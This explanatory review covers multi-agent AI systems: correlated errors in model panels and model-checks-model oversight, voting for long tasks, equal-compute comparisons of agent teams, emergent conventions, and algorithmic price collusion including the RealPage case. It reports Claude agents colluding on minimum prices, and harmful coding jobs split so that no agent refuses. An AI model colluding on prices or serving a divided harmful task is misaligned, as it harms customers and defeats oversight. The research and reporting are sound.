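In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective group size of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and roughly 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes. Some of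 the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli counted the answer most people gave as correct. Even so, agreement isn't proof of a correct answer, since the models were wrong about 9% of the time when all nine agreed.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails at once, which pairwise correlation can't capture. If a system always outputs one of its members' answers, no method of voting or choosing between them can be right on a question that all of them missed. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted. That is 5.2%, more than twice the rate Chen expected from the correlations between pairs. The count is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

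Shared mistakes also weaken the common safety measure of having one model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $r$, both accept a share

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

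Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. Tests on 15 openly available models used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. One method found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those correlations, 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims would get past both checkers. Keeping the higher correlation but having each checker accept only 15% of false claims would lower the figure to 6.8%, a bigger improvement than switching families. The measurements also showed little benefit from pairing models of different families. Shared false acceptances fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

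Mixing models is still better than repeating one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers that one strong model had written to each question. On the benchmarks with room for improvement, choosing by agreement across different models worked best of the methods tested. On one benchmark, it picked the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 37% for the strong model's most common answer. Chen also found that a varied group beats repeated runs of one model if its members are about equally good.

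Choosing members by how they behave rather than by who made them may help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared models by how well their replies to ordinary chat prompts compress together as computer files, since replies with similar structure compress better. Groups of five chosen to be as different as possible by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. This gain is useful but much smaller than independent errors would give.

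### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting to keep a long task from going wrong. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred steps does well on most tests, but it will almost certainly fail a thousand-step task in which every step must be right.

Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

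MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and must return one move and the resulting position. It receives no other history, so a long record of earlier moves cannot cause errors. The system runs the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, several times on each step and counts identical answers as votes. It keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by a fixed number of votes, $k$, then passes the position from that answer to the agent for the next move.

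Before counting a vote, the system discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging and found that it mattered mainly for correlated errors. The model's error rate was around one in a thousand on short responses and about one in ten on those longer than roughly 700 tokens (word fragments). These long responses often kept returning to the same points. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them left more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

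The success formula comes from an old gambling problem. Let $p$ be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image, with every vote swapped, that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The winning sequence has $k$ more right votes than its mirror image, so it is more likely by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. Those are the odds of choosing correctly on one step, and for all $s$ steps the probability is

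$$P_{\text{success}} = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the odds on each step are $99^k$ to 1. For a task of a million steps this gives:

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of a wrong choice on one step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
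| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about one extra vote per step and turns probable failure into near-certain success. Each further vote of lead allows a task 99 times as long at the same reliability. Cutting the task into single moves matters because, if each agent had to produce a long run of moves, correct votes would still match but would be rare, and the number of votes needed would grow exponentially with the length of the run.

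In the real experiment, Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It nearly went wrong at move 10,241, where the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg and the vote took 18 rounds. In the sample responses they print, two wrong answers made the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate answers, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

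### What the result depends on

Meyerson and colleagues chose both the plan and the size of the steps for MAKER. They instructed every agent to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. Models often produce this strategy when asked, but in the experiment no agent had to find it or decide how to divide the work. Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of carrying out instructions, not of having insights.

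They also call it an example of "multi-agent advantage", a solution that a single agent cannot reach. That is true only if the single agent must write out the moves itself. The puzzle has a short, well-known algorithm, and *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a report that models which fail to write out solutions to such puzzles can write a program that produces them. MAKER shows that voting can make an unreliable process extremely reliable, which is useful, but it did not solve a problem that was previously unsolvable.

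Each step had a checkable answer, but the system did not use those answers to check votes during the run. It checked only the form of each response, including whether all 20 disks were present exactly once. The researchers had used known answers beforehand to measure the model's error rate on sample steps, which helped them choose the model and set $k$. For a task without known answers, they would have had to estimate that rate some other way, and an overly optimistic estimate could have ruined the run. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, which is easy for a disk move and hard for a paragraph of advice.

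In a follow-up experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, agents had no ready-made plan. They voted on how to divide a multiplication problem into smaller ones, solved those, and voted again on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. So a group can sometimes work out for itself how to divide a problem, although multiplication has one right answer and a familiar way to break it up.

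Pushkin and Abbé tried MAKER's voting rule on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER's test, they supplied the strategy and each move had a checkable answer. The puzzle takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, so the task was thousands of times shorter than MAKER's. With a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini model solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. The model was almost always right on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones.

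MAKER's formula shows why extra votes can't fix this. If the model is right 40% of the time on one step, and the wrong votes agree with each other, voting with a required lead of three picks the right answer with probability $1/(1+1.5^3)$, or 23%. With a required lead of ten, it does so less than 2% of the time. One such step is enough to make the whole task fail, however reliable the others are, because the next agent receives only the wrong position and can't tell that it is wrong.

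Letting the agents look further ahead did help. When they disagree on a move in LEAD, the system Pushkin and Abbé propose, the model works out the next eight moves instead of one, so a bad choice may lead to a contradiction that the model can correct. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, which suggests that mixing models could help more on this puzzle than it does on exam questions.

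Voting may help little on tasks without one right answer. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, drew up to 64 answers per prompt from small models, grouped them by meaning and returned a typical answer from the largest group. This raised accuracy on mathematics by 10 to 29 percentage points across three models. On open-ended requests, such as brainstorming or creative writing, it added at most 0.3 points on a ten-point quality scale. Nearly all of the 64 answers had the same meaning, apparently because of training to follow instructions, since a version of the same model without that training gave much more varied answers. Making the sampling more random did not help, because it reduced quality more than it increased variety.

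Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work this finely would also be safer. An agent that handles one small step needs little information and few permissions, is easier to audit, and has less opportunity to conspire with others. This is a good argument about what a single agent could do on its own. But an agent that sees only its own step cannot tell what the whole task is for, so it would have no reason to refuse its part of a harmful one. This happened when Jones and colleagues split up harmful programming jobs.

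## Do groups of AI agents outperform one agent given the same resources?

A vote among a hundred agents uses about a hundred times as much computation as a single answer. If the group does better, that may be because the agents worked well together, or just because they made a hundred attempts. To tell which, researchers need an equal-resource comparison, a test that gives one agent and a group the same total computation.

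Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a group that beat a single agent without such a test. A lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents to research different parts at the same time, and combines their findings. On an internal test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The group found the answers by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

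The group also used far more computation. Anthropic's data show that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) calculates from this that a group uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, but the figures describe typical use, so the ratio on the internal test may have been different. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The number of tokens, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic's engineers concluded that groups work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

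Even so, one agent might not have done as well with the same number of tokens. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic's lead agent has to save its plan separately because the system cuts off its context at 200,000 tokens. Each subagent starts with an empty context, so a group can use more tokens than a single run could.

### What to compare a group with

When one run can't use the whole budget, the natural alternative is to run the same agent many times separately, then take a vote or, if a program can score the attempts, keep the best one. Comparing a group with this alternative instead of a single run can reverse a result. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalysed experiments on debate, in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, five debating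 agents were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote over the five answers those agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. The group was therefore more accurate than a single run, but the debate used extra computation and made it less accurate than a vote on its initial answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 474 comparisons, across nine published studies, of a group of agents with either repeated sampling or a baseline matched on a resource. The groups were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average, and did no better in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical re-examinations of earlier claims, so the literature as a whole may report better results for groups.

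Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an explanation. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that group members write on the basis of $C$. Then

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue from the original text, but it can't add one. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, with the same limit on reasoning tokens for one agent and for five designs of group. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the groups between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens the best groups had almost caught up.

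The inequality applies only if the single agent makes full use of what it sees. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a chain of agents did better than one agent. The inequality also applies only if no agent can get new information while working. Agents that search the web or run tests can, so results from quiz questions may not apply to them.

### Finding flaws, building a game and pooling facts

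Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes three experiments on how well groups of Claude agents work together. In the most successful one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and they could post on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which reports were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

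However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage may therefore have come mostly from being free to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens as the group, but no forum. The group's search, though much larger, also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Members of the group did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated search in future.

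An agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Building software together is harder, as Anthropic found when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to make a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. It measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged into the main version, and code sharing, which is how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

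The five models coordinated in very different ways. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Their merge rate also fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but they avoided conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while sharing a relatively large amount of code. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and every group produced a bad game. The experiment didn't include a single agent for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a group does better than one agent.

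The third experiment tested whether groups can combine what their members know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Other facts were each known to only one agent, and together these favoured the right option. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups fail in a similar way, because members don't mention what only they know, or don't press the point once the others seem to agree.

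Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, had similar results. Five debating agents, each with part of the evidence, chose the correct option out of four 18.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one agent that had all the evidence. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. When the researcher replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions, the group's accuracy rose to 24.8%, apparently because the real messages had reinforced the wrong answer.

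One agent with all the facts is therefore the better design when permissions allow it. When permissions keep the facts separate, a group may be the only way to combine them, and the Mythos 5 result suggests that the strongest models are becoming good at combining them.

### Gains and losses by type of task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of group. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised groups had a coordinator, decentralised groups debated as equals, and hybrid groups had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. One model was no longer available for two of the tests, which left 260 combinations of model, test and design. Single agents and groups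 had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so each member of a group could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

The table shows average scores, with each group's change relative to the single agent.

| Type of task | One agent | Best kind of group | Change, best kind | Change, worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
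| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tests and kinds of group, the average change was −0.3%. The command-line and software results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in those results mean little.

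Transcripts suggest why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. A financial question divides into parts such as news, official filings and the effect on operations, which agents can research at the same time before a coordinator combines the results. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the blocks in place and crafts the wall. One group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up tokens that the task needed.

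Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination overhead is just as high. The tendency is plausible, but the evidence for the exact threshold is weak. The threshold is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and the data can't establish whether one of them, the effect of adding agents, is positive or negative. Office work is also an exception in the table, since groups did slightly better there even though a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

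The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Groups took between 11 and 44 turns on a task, compared with about 7 for a single agent, so they could do much less reasoning per turn. An agent that works for hours has far more tokens available for communicating with other agents.

### Ten teams of ten

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on 12 tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, writing formal proofs and exploiting a known browser flaw. Each agent had 12 hours. The researchers compared three ways to use 100 agents: separately, in ten teams of ten, or, on four of the tasks, in a single team of 100. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. Each arrangement was scored by the best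 solution any of its agents submitted.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. They also scored 8% to 30% higher than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. The biggest improvement over separate agents was on a hard task in formal mathematics, where the best of the 100 agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

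A simple formula accounts for much of this. If attempts have an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and their scores follow a bell curve, the best of $N$ attempts will on average score

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

Here $a_N$ is how far the best of $N$ attempts usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about $52.1 + 11.8 \times 2.51 = 81.7$. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about $79.0 + 8.5 \times 1.54 = 92.1$. The predicted gain from using teams is therefore 13%, and the measured gain was 17%.

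Separate agents benefit most from luck, but their average score is low. One huge team makes only a single attempt, so it gains nothing from luck and wins only if its average is much higher. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Wang and colleagues think copying caused the drop. In one small team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps ten agents build on a good idea, but it can lead a hundred to converge on the same one, much as a scent trail draws a whole ant colony onto one branch of a bridge. The evidence is weak, because there were only one to five runs at each size above ten, and the forum's index didn't show the largest teams all of their older posts.

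On three tasks, teams did worse than separate agents when a manager agent assigned all the work and the others could not talk to each other. In finance, however, Kim and colleagues had found that a coordinator produced the largest gain, possibly because it is fairly obvious how to divide up a financial question, whereas nobody knows in advance which approach will make a program fast.

Two cost comparisons also favour groups on long tasks. *AgentRadio* (2026) reports that a team of four Claude Opus 4.6 agents succeeded on 62.1% of tasks at about $19 per task, while the best of six solo runs succeeded on 37.9% at about $18. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a solo agent each had 20 hours to speed up software that runs a language model. Their results were close when each had spent $200, which was all the solo agent managed to spend before the deadline. The team went on to spend $509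 and produced the fastest version. When time is short, a group can be useful simply because it can spend money faster.

### What makes a task suit a group

The clearest gains come on tasks with separable parts, but only some parts of a task may be separable. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate a program that they could run but whose code they couldn't read. The teams beat solo agents but cost three to seven times as much, so the two didn't have equal resources. Adding helpers to investigate how the program behaved kept improving the result up to 16, the largest number tried. Helpers that wrote code stopped improving it after the first four, because the lead agent had more and more pieces to fit together.

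Groups also do better when agents can check results as they go. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had agents play 25 unfamiliar puzzle games in which players can easily tell when they have completed a level. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that shared their findings solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team took 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The team's wins all came from four games, though these included one that no agent had solved alone in 64 attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better, a pair that communicated did no better than two separate attempts. Without a reliable check, agents may drop a good solution for a worse one that others prefer, as in the experiments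 with split facts.

Even on a suitable task, each agent needs enough resources of its own. In one of the games, teams of five finished 65% of the time when each member had a full allowance of moves. When five agents had to share one agent's allowance, they never got past the first level, and a single agent with that allowance did better. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues, who divided a small budget among several agents, found so many losses.

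The third feature is that members depend little on each other, though they may still communicate often. Park and colleagues describe a team that set a record for packing irregular pieces into a rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its program was too slow. A second agent wrote a fast version using only the first agent's message, and a third then improved the scoring rule. Each agent could use or ignore the others' ideas, and a failed attempt did not set the others back. In Anthropic's game-building groups, by contrast, one agent's change could make another's unusable. MAKER's agents also depended on each other's work, which is why the system needed a vote at every move.

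Looking for software flaws and searching an organisation's files for passwords both have all three features. In the password search, each agent can take its own folders, check a password by trying it, and carry on whether or not the others find anything.

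## What do groups of AI agents do that nobody asked for?

Groups of agents develop habits, prices and conflicts that no user requested. Researchers have studied this most closely with choices that don't matter, such as which letter of the alphabet to pick, because any agreement must come from the agents' interactions.

### How a group settles on a convention

The naming game is a standard model of how conventions form. Two randomly chosen members of a population each pick a name from the same list without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ, and then another random pair plays. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents, using ten letters as the names. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could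 see only its own last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider group, so it had no reason to try to match anyone but its current partner.

Matches were rare at first, but by about round 15 nearly every group had settled on a single letter. Only groups of agents running Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly.

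Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A from the start, so the group settled on A. But groups also developed preferences that their members didn't start with. When Llama 3.1 agents with no history had to choose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet groups of these agents strongly favoured M.

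The agents showed no bias until their third meeting, so testing a new agent would not have revealed it. Before then they treated the letters alike, almost always repeating a letter that had matched and switching after a mismatch. At the third meeting, an agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56%. This made matches on M slightly more common, and because agents repeated letters that had matched, the small preference grew until every agent used M.

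Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word given each memory, then simulated the game from those probabilities. They used pairs of words that carry social meaning and found that a group could create a bias, or amplify or reverse one its members already had. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

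Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand practically always. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. So a small trial can mislead, as it can with termites. All the agents in a group ran on the same model and any two could meet, so groups that mix models and have more realistic connections may behave differently.

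Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. Once a group had settled on a letter, they added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups dropped the weaker letter without any added agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The comparison between models is rough, because the group with the 2% result was larger than the others and its agents had shorter memories. Still, an attacker who controls a few agents might be able to change what a whole group does.

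### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents know only about their own partners. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, August 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had groups of up to 1,000 agents choose between two meaningless options. Here, agents took turns choosing again, and each saw everyone else's current choice when its turn came. They had no memory, reward or instruction to agree.

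Let $m$ be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The probability that the next agent picks the first was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, plays a similar part to the exponent in the ants' choice rule. Suppose the split is 60 to 40, so $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, the next agent joins the majority 60% of the time, which leaves the split about where it was. With $\beta = 3.5$, it joins 80% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. Reaching full agreement in a reasonable time takes a majority force of roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$ in a group of $N$, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

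For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, which limited how many agents could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the limit rose steeply with a model's general ability, so current models may well be able to agree in much larger groups. However, the evidence for the largest groups is limited, since the researchers timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000.

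The limit seems to come from reading the list. A re-analysis in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) found that agents followed a three-to-one majority at every group size, but responded less to narrow majorities as the list grew. Whether a bigger group agrees more or less easily therefore depends on what its members can see. This also explains why size had the opposite effect in the naming game, where an agent never had more than five meetings to consider.

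De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but do not show agents working together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). Nothing in the experiment depended on which option won.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Conventions among agents matter more when they harm people outside the group. Two shops that sell similar goods would both earn more if both charged high prices, but each can win customers by undercutting the other, which normally brings prices down. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put simple learning programs in charge of such shops. The programs had no information about the market, could not send messages and had no instruction to cooperate.

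They used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every combination of prices that the two shops might have charged last time, and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

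$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is last period's pair of prices, $a$ is the price the program chose, $\pi$ is the profit it earned, and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. A program first chooses prices at random, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate.

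Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is the profit if the shops acted as a single monopoly. Two programs reached between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings, with 85% in the main case. Three programs reached 64% and four reached 56%. In similar experiments with people, groups of three or four sellers have usually found it much harder to keep prices up.

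The researchers attributed this to punishment. When they made one program cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually rose back, so undercutting was unprofitable. Consistent with this explanation, the gain dropped to 16% when the programs gave little weight to future profit.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), a replication from October, also found high prices but disputes the explanation. A one-period price cut was indeed unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible departure from each pair's pattern would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stayed high because neither program tried the more profitable strategy. That is hard to reconcile with the original study's calculation that programs in the main case gave up only about 0.2% of the profit available to them. Other researchers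 had already suspected poor exploration, including Abada and Lambin, whose work is discussed in *Learning to Charge More* (2025). High prices may not even need threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that customers can also overpay when one seller uses a standard learning method that makes no threats and the other responds to it in a natural way.

A more practical objection is that the programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings. Petrol stations in Germany change their prices about once an hour, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), and at that rate the learning would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But what a program learns with one partner is of limited use with another. When the researchers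 paired programs that had trained separately, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

The market was also artificial, in that demand was usually stable and the sellers stayed the same. When one seller came and went at random, the gain fell below 60%. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also notes that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. So although the experiment is good evidence that independent programs can keep prices high, we can infer little from it about how often they do.

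Language models can collude in far fewer than 850,000 periods, because they already have the concept of a price war. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, between three and eight Claude agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using the public board that listed what everyone charged, much as ants coordinate through a scent trail.

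Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, though those prices would be much lower. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost, so the case for collusion is much stronger with the private channel than without it.

### Rivals' data in one program

The programs in these experiments had access only to each other's public prices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), rent-recommendation software from the Texas company RealPage collected unpublished data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to all of them. The department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January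 2025.

The complaint alleged that landlords broke competition law by agreeing to share this data through RealPage, and by agreeing to use software that would align their prices. Each landlord had its own contract with the company, so it could receive a recommendation based on its rivals' leases without seeing those leases or speaking to the rivals, although the complaint also describes meetings where landlords discussed pricing. Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025). In National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage defended its past use of unpublished data, which it described as aggregated and anonymised.

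According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices, so the machines didn't invent a cartel on their own. The case matters here because rivals' records could influence a landlord's rents even if the landlord had no access to them. One program had access to all the records and used them to recommend rents to each landlord.

The settlement, which the two sides proposed in November 2025, therefore mainly restricts data:

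- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own unpublished data and public information, with limited exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models only on unpublished data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- Its existing models may not estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state.
- It may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
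- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The settlement makes one exception, with limits to prevent indirect sharing. A building with less than two years of history may borrow another owner's data if its own owner has nothing comparable, but the data must come from a different metropolitan area, and competing owners in the same area may not borrow the same data. RealPage pays no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025).

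A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, but the case against landlords continued. On 6 July 2026 the government filed a proposed settlement, still subject to court approval, with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that the settlement would bar Willow Bridge from pooling data from different owners, even when they are all its clients, and would require it to help the government with its claims against the remaining defendants.

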